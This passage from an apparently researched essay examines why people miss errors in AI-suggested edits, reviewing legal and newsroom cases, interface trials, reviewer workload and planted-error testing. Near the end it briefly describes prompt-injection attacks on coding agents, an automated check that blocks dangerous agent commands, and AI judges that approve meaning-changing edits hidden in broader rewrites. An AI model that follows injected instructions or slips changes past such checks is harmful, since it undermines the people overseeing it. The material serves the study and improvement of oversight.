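In the causal model, a heavier workload makes reviews shallower because reviewers skim to get through the queue and lose the motivation to review carefully. Giving them more time to review should fix the problem if skimming is the only cause, but could make it worse if motivation matters too. One developer reported being "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code" after a few hours of reading AI code.

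Polished code reportedly makes reviewers less careful. According to one post, they "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". The researchers suggest that people become more suspicious, however, when they see an AI give different results from one run to the next. That would fit the flight simulator experiment, in which people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied.

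The claims about missing reasons are the most useful for understanding edits. A reviewer can ask a colleague what their code was for, but with AI code there may be nobody to ask. According to the posts, the reviewer then has to spend time "reconstructing intent", may still have nothing reliable to judge the code against, and finds the work discouraging.

The extra time and the missed errors both make a check less worthwhile. If a missing reason tripled the time needed for the five-second check in the earlier example and halved its chance of catching an error, the check would take 15 seconds and save only 5.4 seconds.

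Shallow review may also lead to more shallow review, because a reviewer who skims one change understands the program less well and is worse equipped to review the next. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

These are all claims that people made online, and the number of posts making a claim is weak evidence that it's true, because two hundred developers may be repeating one popular article. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell are over-represented, and that AI may have written some of the posts. They offer the model as a set of hypotheses.

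The claim about lost intent would be easy to test. Researchers could give two groups the same faulty code, explain the author's purpose to only one group, and let everyone take as long as they liked. If the group without the explanation still caught fewer faults, that would show that extra time doesn't make up for not knowing the purpose.

### Routine edits that did damage

In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers in a copyright case brought by music publishers, explained under penalty of perjury how the company's AI model, Claude, introduced citation errors. Dukanovic gave Claude a link to an article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The formatting also introduced errors into two other citations, for instance changing the title "Computing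 Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation".

When her team checked the citations, they opened the link, confirmed that the article supported their expert's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They didn't notice that the title and authors in the footnote differed from the article's, though comparing the titles would have taken seconds. Checking the substance first was sensible, because getting an article's title wrong does less harm than citing one that doesn't support the argument.

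In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers' lawyers spotted a citation error in an expert's declaration and raised it at a hearing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it unclear how a human check could have missed "a complete change in article title". The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the problem undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

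Anthropic's expert argued for a 25% margin of error in a sample of Claude's records, while the publishers wanted 5%. The judge chose about 11.3%, which required Anthropic to hand over five million records. A 25% margin would have required about one million under the same formula. The bad citation may not have caused the difference, since both sides' experts had agreed that any margin from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid.

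A smaller change crashed a computer system. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes an AI that was reorganising code, which should not change what the program does. While moving a passage from one file to another, the AI replaced "break", which ends a loop, with "continue", which starts the loop's next round. As a result, the program looped endlessly.

Of these cases, this one is most like the change from "may" to "will". Code that moves between files usually appears in a diff as one block removed and another added, so the old word and the new one may be far apart on the screen. A commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on people to check the move. A program that compared the two blocks could have found the changed word immediately.

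In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer told the California Court of Appeal that he had written drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, run the results through other AI tools to look for errors, and filed them without reading them. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon identifies the other tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Twenty-one of the 23 quotations from court cases in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the quoted words. The lawyer might not have noticed this just by reading the enhanced brief, because invented quotations can sound like real ones. If his account is right, comparing the brief with his own draft would have shown him quotations he had not included, and he could then have looked them up. His account doesn't establish which tool invented which quotation, so the tools he used as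 checkers may have added some.

The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could invent legal sources, which suggests that he didn't check because he misjudged the error rate rather than because he was fatigued. The opposing lawyers didn't alert the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only when the judges asked for an explanation. The court ordered him to pay $10,000 and sent its opinion to the state bar. The judges considered his client's arguments and rejected her appeal on the merits.

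The Pakistani newspaper Dawn made a mistake that was much easier to spot when it printed a chatbot's offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version" in a report on October's car sales (quoted in KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*). In a notice headed *Regret* (2025), Dawn admitted that someone had used AI to edit the report, against the paper's policy, and that text left over from the editing had appeared in the article.

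Anyone who read that sentence attentively should have caught it, so probably nobody read the final copy properly before it went to print. Dawn removed the text from the online version and said it was investigating, but didn't say in its notice what else the AI had changed. A wrong sales figure would have been far harder to notice than a chatbot's offer of help, and without that offer, readers might never have learned that AI had edited the report.

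Few of these accounts mention tiredness. One case that does, from February 2026, involved extracting quotations rather than editing. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica put a blog post into ChatGPT and got paraphrases instead of the blogger's actual words, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. He didn't compare them with the post. The blogger said he had never said them, and the site retracted the article, calling the quotations fabricated in its *Editor's Note* (2026). Futurism's *Drawing Lines* quotes the reporter as saying he had been working "from bed with a fever and very little sleep".

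Another lawyer said in his apology that he had Claude draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", Bloomberg Government reports in *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. He sent the draft to a colleague for fact-checking and looked at the cited cases in a general way, but didn't double-check the quotations.

These explanations may be true, but the people giving them had jobs or reputations to protect, and illness or a deadline is a better excuse than indifference. Some of them may also have worked out only afterwards why they hadn't checked, as several of the 12 interviewees did.

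### How an error becomes a case

An error becomes a public case only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and has a reason to publicize it. The publishers wanted to embarrass a legal opponent, and the blogger was defending his own words. Readers of a clinic report usually don't have the pilot's data or a reason to look for it.

Fabricated quotations are also unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look for the words in the source. A small invented example shows how much this can distort the picture:

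| | Fabricated quotations | Changes like "may" to "will" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach readers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that become public cases | 10% | 0.01% |
| Public cases | 100 | 1 |

Fabricated quotations were a tenth as common as changes of certainty, but someone who had only the public cases would think they were a hundred times as common.

Even a large count of court cases about AI fabrications doesn't give an error rate. To calculate one, a researcher would also need to know how many filings people had prepared with AI and how many fabrications nobody had found. The count could rise while the error rate fell, if more people used AI or if judges and opponents searched harder for mistakes.

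Cases are also poor evidence of which conditions make failures more likely. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers who filed fabricated quotations had been in a hurry. That would be evidence against hurrying only if fewer than 60% of the lawyers who used AI and filed accurate briefs had been in a hurry too. The lawyers with accurate briefs never had to explain themselves to a judge, so a researcher would have to ask them.

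## Trials of interfaces that prompt people to check

A design that helps with one step of checking may do nothing for the others. Colouring the word "will" could help if the clinic report's author doesn't notice it, but not if the author sees it and has no time to look up the pilot's results. A trial of a design therefore also tests a theory about why people miss errors. Like the experiments on stated reasons, it should measure how people handle harmless suggestions as well as harmful ones.

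### Making people think first

A forcing step is an interface feature that makes the reviewer think or act before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

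One forcing step made people choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, in case they were accepting the AI's answer only because they had none of their own. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, in case they were answering too fast. The third showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button, on the theory that people think harder about advice they have asked for.

| | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
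|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so people with forcing steps must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. They probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The three forcing steps had similar effects, so we can't tell from the experiment which theory is correct.

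People rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a version less tended to do better when its AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, forcing steps mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at identifying the ingredient to remove.

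Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A pause may help only if people can work out the answer during it. Most people can do that when identifying the rice on a plate, but predicting violence is hard even with more time to think.

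Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait before each of the 40 edits would add 20 minutes, but even a perfect check saved only 18 seconds per edit in the earlier cost-benefit example. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing, reports that when researchers made people wait a few seconds before they could click links in emails, fewer fell for phishing, but everyone lost time on ordinary links. An editor could reserve forcing steps for edits that change a claim. For example, before showing "will", it could ask how certain the author is that the schedule reduces waiting times.

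### Asking what the AI assumed

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to editing. In one-hour sessions, 214 people judged AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

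Before giving their final judgment, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither question was clearly better than no question. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how often they rejected good drafts.

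A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. In it, the question about assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with no question. The analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the good ones, although the raw figures show the opposite. The researchers may have accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the question about assumptions helped.

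It would suit the clinic report well. If the author had to name what "will" assumes, they might answer that the pilot's result wasn't due to chance, and then realise they don't know whether that's true.

Users of both questions found the "what if" question more helpful, although it did worse. A company that relied on its users' preference could therefore pick the wrong question, and including either one might drive users away. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva argues in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that people doing routine work "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even beneficial ones. The same article describes a system that gauges how much each person relies on the AI and intervenes more with heavy users of its suggestions, which could make it less annoying for careful reviewers.

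### Showing the old text beside the new

A chatbot usually returns a whole new draft, so the author has to find the changes. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals and found that 17% copied the new version unchanged. The researchers built an editor called InkSync that shows each suggestion inside the document, with deleted words in red and new words in green.

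In the first trial, 52 people spent five minutes on each of three emails for an imaginary travel agency. They rated suggestions much easier to integrate when a chatbot placed them in the document (4.3 out of 5) than when it only described them in a chat window (3.2), and they edited faster. But the finished emails contained almost as many typos and informal phrases, an average of 11.6 compared with 12.8, and this difference could be due to chance.

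Emails from the versions with a chatbot, including those that displayed changes in the text, were also more likely to contain a major factual error than emails from the versions without a chatbot (14.8% compared with 6%). Some emails recommended a zoo that had closed years before. An author can see that an edit adds a zoo without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a side-by-side display makes "may" and "will" easy to compare but doesn't include the pilot's results.

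Where suggestions appear also affects how much people change. In *AnchoredAI* (2025), people who received AI comments attached to particular passages changed less of their essays than people who received feedback in a chat window. One chat user said, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." Smaller revisions leave less to check, but they may also leave more of the original faults uncorrected.

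*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a design that highlights places where a change might help and gives a one-word clue when the writer points at one. The writer has to make the edit, so there is no finished edit to accept unread. This could work well for rewording an argument, but it would be a tedious way to remove 39 small mistakes.

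### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting might help people who read everything but don't know where to look closely. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, for instance by removing the "no" from "no significant differences". Some translators saw no highlights. For the others, highlights marked words the translation model was unsure of, words a separate error-detecting model had flagged, or words at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

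Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the critical errors. Highlights based on other translators' corrections were not clearly better than automatic ones, and neither kind made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators worked more slowly with highlights than they did without them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds worked faster with them on social media posts.

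In the rest of the text, translators into Italian changed more than twice as much when they had highlights, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. With only three translators per condition in each language, individual habits could explain much of this. But highlights may lead some people to change correct text and others to neglect text that isn't highlighted.

The translators mostly disliked the highlights. Several called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes", and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help. But the translators were right that many highlights were unnecessary, since they left at least 60% of the highlighted text unchanged.

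MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consultancy Accenture. According to Fortune (2024), 140 research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output. One group saw highlights for likely errors and omissions, another also saw highlights for text that was probably correct, and a third saw none. MIT Sloan reports that highlighting only likely errors and omissions gave the best balance between accuracy and speed. Highlighting more kinds of text isn't necessarily better, since marking correct text gives people more to look at without directing them to an error.

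Highlighting supporting evidence can make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the facts behind each answer made them nearly 25% faster, but also tended to make them believe the answer was right.

It is hard to choose what to highlight, because a model can split its probability between two equally good words yet assign a high probability to a wrong one. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers found highlights more useful when they marked the code that a programmer was most likely to change than when they marked the code that the model had considered least probable. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that its method for finding uncertain passages has the most trouble detecting a model's confident errors, and that readers may assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted.

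### Separating changes of meaning from changes of form

InkSync also labels any edit that adds new information and offers web searches to check that information. This tests whether people skip checks because they can't tell which edits need one, or because looking things up takes too much work. The AI seems to label edits reliably, since the researchers agreed with its labels on 97.5% of 200 edits.

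In a second trial, 35 people edited travel emails with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to make about half of its suggestions inaccurate. People kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits without the labels and searches, and 43.5% with them. They accepted an average of 2.3 inaccurate edits per email without this help and 1.7 with it, a reduction of about a quarter, although the paper's introduction reports a 44% reduction in accepted errors. When another participant then reviewed the AI's contributions to the finished email, the two stages together kept out or identified 73% of the inaccurate edits.

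Each check took an average of 44 seconds, often with more than one search, and people started about two checks per email. Checking therefore took roughly a minute and a half of a five-minute task. People still accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits. The task without help came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice or growing suspicion. The main comparison also doesn't include how many accurate edits people accepted, so they may have rejected more of everything.

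InkSync's label might not catch the change from "may" to "will", which adds certainty rather than a new fact. An editor for the clinic report could instead set aside every edit that touches a number, a name, a negative or a word expressing certainty. Suppose that six of the 40 edits qualify. The author accepts the other 34 together and spends a minute on each of the six:

| | "Accept all" | Six edits set aside |
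|---|---|---|
| Author's time | A second or two | About six minutes |
| Edits the author examines | None | Six |
| What happens to "will" | The author accepts it unread | The author sees it beside "may" and can check the pilot's results |

Examining all 40 edits this closely would take 40 minutes. But the time saved depends on the classifier, which sorts the edits. If it classifies "will" as an improvement in tone, the word ends up among the 34 edits the author accepts unread. The report is then as wrong as it would have been with "accept all", but the author has spent six minutes checking and has more reason to think the meaning is safe.

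The classifier can also miss a harmful edit when it applies its rules correctly. For example, shortening "may reduce waiting times for first appointments" to "may reduce waiting times" extends the claim to every appointment without changing a number, a name, a negative or a word expressing certainty.

To see how much these misses matter, imagine 100 reports with one harmful edit each, and an author who catches 80% of the harmful edits that the program sets aside but none of the others:

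| Harmful edits the classifier sets aside | Caught | Set aside but accepted | Never set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If the same author would have caught 45 by reading an unsorted list, the better classifier helps a lot and the worse one does harm. In general, sorting helps only if the classifier sets aside a larger share of the harmful edits than the author's catch rate on an unsorted list divided by their catch rate on the edits set aside. Here that threshold is 45/80, or about 56%. A label such as "not checked for meaning" on the remaining 34 edits might remind the author to skim them.

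### Warnings that change their appearance

Warnings that interrupt people are better at making them notice a risk than warnings they can ignore. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study of web browsing in which 79% of people heeded warnings that blocked the page, while only 13% heeded warnings that appeared alongside it. But people can get used to blocking warnings too. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people who learn to ignore warnings in one system may ignore similar ones elsewhere.

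Changing a warning's appearance should help if people ignore it because it looks familiar. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a three-week study of 102 students who installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. The warning always looked the same for some students but kept changing for others, for instance in colour or animation.

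Students who saw a fixed warning and students who saw a changing one both rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the first group rejected 55% and the second rejected 76%. Both groups could have learned that installing a risky app did no harm, so that can't explain the gap, which is probably due to habituation.

The changing look slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning lowered the odds of heeding the next by about 2.7% with the fixed look and 1.2% with the changing one. If those rates continued, adherence to the changing warning would also fall to 55% after about seven weeks. *SoK* likewise concludes that changing warnings eventually lose their effect.

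The students saw an average of five warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. Someone working with a coding agent can face as many permission prompts in a single day as the students saw in the whole study, so any benefit from varying their appearance might wear off much sooner. Students were also more likely to heed a warning after at least a day without one, which suggests that showing fewer prompts would help too.

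Other results on habituation are less consistent. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports that a 2019 replication attempt added a cash incentive to a study of habituation to warnings and did not reproduce the original data.

Varying a warning's appearance helps people notice it, but they still have to know how to respond. The students had a list of four permissions to reject, whereas the author has no such list for "will". Röttger and colleagues' warnings that AI tends to exaggerate opinions also didn't change how often people edited, perhaps because the warnings didn't identify the exaggerated sentence.

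### How long the trials lasted

Few of these trials lasted long enough for a design to become familiar:

| Design | Longest trial described here | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps | One hour | Online participants judging AI drafts |
| Old and new text shown together | 20 minutes | Professionals editing practice emails |
| Labels on edits that add information | 20 minutes | Professionals editing practice emails |
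| Highlighting | Up to two weeks | Professional translators working on assigned texts |
| Warnings with a changing look | Three weeks | Students installing apps on their own phones |

None of these trials followed people through weeks of their ordinary work. The highlighting trial came closest, but Sarti and colleagues compared translators with and without highlights and did not measure whether the highlights helped less by the end. The view that separates changes of meaning from changes of form was not tested directly, and the only related trial tested InkSync's labels.

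Short trials can underestimate or overestimate how well an interface works over time. If Vance and colleagues had stopped after the first day, they would have found both warnings equally good, because the advantage of the changing one appeared only as people got used to the other. A forcing step could work well for 15 minutes and then lose its effect as people start to click through it without thinking.

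## Organising review: workload, second checks and legal duties

An organisation can change what people review and how much, as well as the interface they use. Some researchers want to redesign tools and jobs so that people can keep reviewing well. Anthropic has instead given most routine approvals to an automated check.

### Who should approve routine actions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge's plant operators, someone who spends the day approving an agent's steps loses the practice and knowledge needed to judge them. Fatigue could also make the tools worse, because developers often train AI models on human feedback and tired reviewers tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count these approvals as successes, later models may produce more such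 plans. The researchers suggest this could happen but have not measured it.

They want developers to build in pauses, questions and clearer displays. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and to drop targets that reward people for approving a lot of output.

Anthropic bases its case mainly on its experiment, in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In auto mode, the check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service).

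Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, to save people's attention for decisions that do. But their argument suggests that auto mode returns control to users at a bad moment, when something unusual has happened and they haven't been following. Anthropic's results suggest that people who click through prompts haven't been following either.

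Neither side has tested whether people who see fewer requests review the remaining ones better. If seeing fewer requests only kept people reviewing as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. They would probably need clearer information about what each command does, as well as fewer requests.

Mitchell and colleagues answer two likely objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions in a plan already under way. The other objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that reading explanations takes the same attention that heavy AI use wears down, and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, since it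 includes self-reports and an early study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which doesn't show that those people became worse reviewers.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted the case against constant prompts in August 2026 but pointed out that auto mode still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation in which none of 720 such attacks (72 scenarios tried ten times each) succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to about 4% of all scenarios working, but real attackers don't choose at random. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

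He also wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects people even when nobody is paying attention, because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to. Restricting access helps less with editing, since an AI editor has to be able to change words. The clinic could give its AI editor only a copy of the report and lock the sentences that state results, but the AI could still introduce errors elsewhere.

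Removing prompts may also move the work of review to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and that engineers at Adobe and Nuro receive finished pull requests to review. These customers may have been more productive anyway. If auto mode did cause the increase, reviewers will approve fewer small steps and read more large changes. Mitchell and colleagues favour reviewing related actions together, but this works only if reviewers have time to read the result.

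### Which edits should wait for a person

Whether an edit should wait for a person depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The clinic might use rules like these:

| | Still a private draft | About to go out |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | Accept automatically | Accept automatically, or glance at the whole batch |
| "May" changed to "will" | Accept for now, but keep a record | Check against the pilot's results |

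A change to a claim is easy to reverse until the report is published. The author could check all such changes together just before publication, when they have the pilot's results open. This would interrupt the author less, but the software would need to keep a list of the changes and block publication until someone has reviewed them.

An undo button helps people who notice their own mistakes, as the correction key did in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment. But it could let more harmful edits through if it makes people less careful at first. Suppose an author normally catches 60% of harmful edits, but only 40% after getting an undo button. If they later notice and reverse a quarter of the rest, they catch 55% in total. They would have to reverse a third of the rest to get back to 60%.

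### Limits on time and volume

European rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images of bags for at most 20 minutes before they take a break or change position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening. In one of Buser's experiments, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others took none. The breaks didn't affect threat detection, but screeners without them reported more distress.

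In a four-month study at a working airport, a group of screeners worked in sessions of up to an hour. Their detection rate fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired, so this doesn't show that everyone can work well for an hour. On average, they said it became difficult to continue after about 39 minutes.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women. The experts were as likely to detect cancer after 200 cases as at the start, even though 200 cases took most of them more than two hours. Over those cases, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% because they raised fewer false alarms.

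These experts became more accurate even as they worked faster and objected less, though a log of clicks would make them look increasingly careless. The GitHub reviewers who came to approve more and comment less could also have become more accurate.

The mammogram experts were highly trained and chose their own breaks, so the result supports letting people choose when to stop but doesn't support requiring them to work for two hours. An earlier Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss did find a small decline, with experts detecting about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than in the first ten.

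For edits, a limit on pace or volume therefore has more support than a fixed time limit. The limit has to apply to the AI tool as well as the reviewer. If a team can properly review 100 edits a day and the tool suggests 150, the team will have 1,000 unreviewed edits after 20 working days and will be under pressure to approve them unread.

The evidence for rotation is less direct. Airport screeners change position about every 20 minutes, but these studies didn't isolate the effect of changing tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, so they keep the skills they need to judge the AI. The clinic's author could, for example, write one section of every report without AI. Switching may also increase false alarms, which rose again among the mammogram experts after each break.

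### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports test screeners during ordinary work by inserting stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices and gives immediate feedback. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their planted-threat score.

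Screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items than of the planted threats, so a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors may not catch 90% of real ones. Some planted threats are too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. In interviews, other screeners described problems such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Similarly, an author who caught a planted edit that changed "waiting times" to "waiting tables" might still miss a subtler error such as "will".

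Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones, at least if the two are alike. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%. Detection of the commonly planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The change for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that was never planted did not improve. A company that plants only wrong numbers may therefore train its reviewers to find wrong numbers without making them any less likely to miss a wrong "will".

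Eye tracking supports this explanation, because people tended to look first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted letter. Detection of that letter improved even in people who received no feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that planting targets worked mainly by making them seem more common. Caruso and colleagues linked feedback on every item to more reluctance to report targets, but feedback can help here because people hear only about the planted errors, which also makes errors seem common.

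Having a second person check each edit may help as much as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case.

### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose the clinic's software plants harmful edits among the real ones, and the author catches 80% of them. The uncertainty about the author's true detection rate depends on the number planted:

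| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

Twenty planted errors are too few to distinguish a fairly poor reviewer from a very good one. If the author reviews 40 edits a day and one in 50 is planted, it takes 125 working days to reach 100 planted errors. A team of ten, each with the same workload, would reach 100 in about two and a half weeks, so planted errors are much more practical for testing a team than one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of errors the team catches, the clinic would need about 80 planted errors before the change and 80 after.

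Ranking individual reviewers is harder. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The airport needed an average of 125 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats, before a score leads to consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.9 took 481 threats, more than the average screener saw in six months. The numbers for edits could differ because they depend on how much reviewers vary.

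The clinic would also need to include harmless edits in the score. Its software must restore the original wording even if the author misses the planted error, or the planted "will" could appear in the published report. Airport screeners who spot a planted threat have to inspect the bag again without it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance in other ways. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may concentrate on spotting the tests.

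### Auditing edits after approval

An audit avoids the problem of unrealistic errors because a second person re-examines real edits that someone has already accepted. The choice of sample greatly affects how many harmful edits the audit includes. Suppose an author has accepted 1,000 edits, of which 50 change a claim. If 10% of those 50 and 0.5% of the other 950 are harmful, a random audit of 100 edits would include about one harmful edit on average. Auditing all 50 changes to claims and 50 of the other edits would include about five.

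Auditing the 50 ordinary edits finds few errors, but it is still worthwhile because it can reveal harmful edits that the software failed to recognise as changes to claims. If the auditors find one, there could be about 19 among the 950, although that estimate would be very rough.

### When a second AI checks the edits

A second AI can check far more edits than a second person, but its verdict can depend on how an edit is presented. As described earlier, Kaliutau found that AI judges were more likely to approve a changed qualifier when the surrounding text had also been reworded. He then gave the judges the same rewrites with a short checklist of changes to look for: facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause. They were to reject a passage that changed any of these, even if the gist was the same.

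| AI judge | Harmful edit alone | In a broader rewrite | In the rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% approved | 79% approved | 24% approved |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau set in advance, mostly because some judges returned too few usable answers. This probably doesn't matter much, because all eight differences were large and the missing answers could not have reversed any of them.

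The checklist might also make judges reject good rewrites, which is a bigger problem. Kaliutau tested for this only with passages that differed from the original in their heading. With the checklist, GLM rejected eight of these 77 passages, or about 10%. It might reject good rewrites of whole passages more often. If an AI check sends too many harmless edits back to the author, the author may start approving its warnings without reading them.

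In 166 wrongly approved rewrites, only 26 of the judges' stated reasons contained both the original qualifier and its replacement. A person who read the reasons instead of the text would usually not have known that the qualifier had changed.

An organisation that adds an AI check should therefore ask it specific questions about the claims, rather than whether the meaning is broadly the same. The check could compare each old sentence with the new one as well as read the whole passage. Kaliutau suggests planting known changes to measure how often a check approves them, and showing human reviewers the original wording beside the edited sentence.

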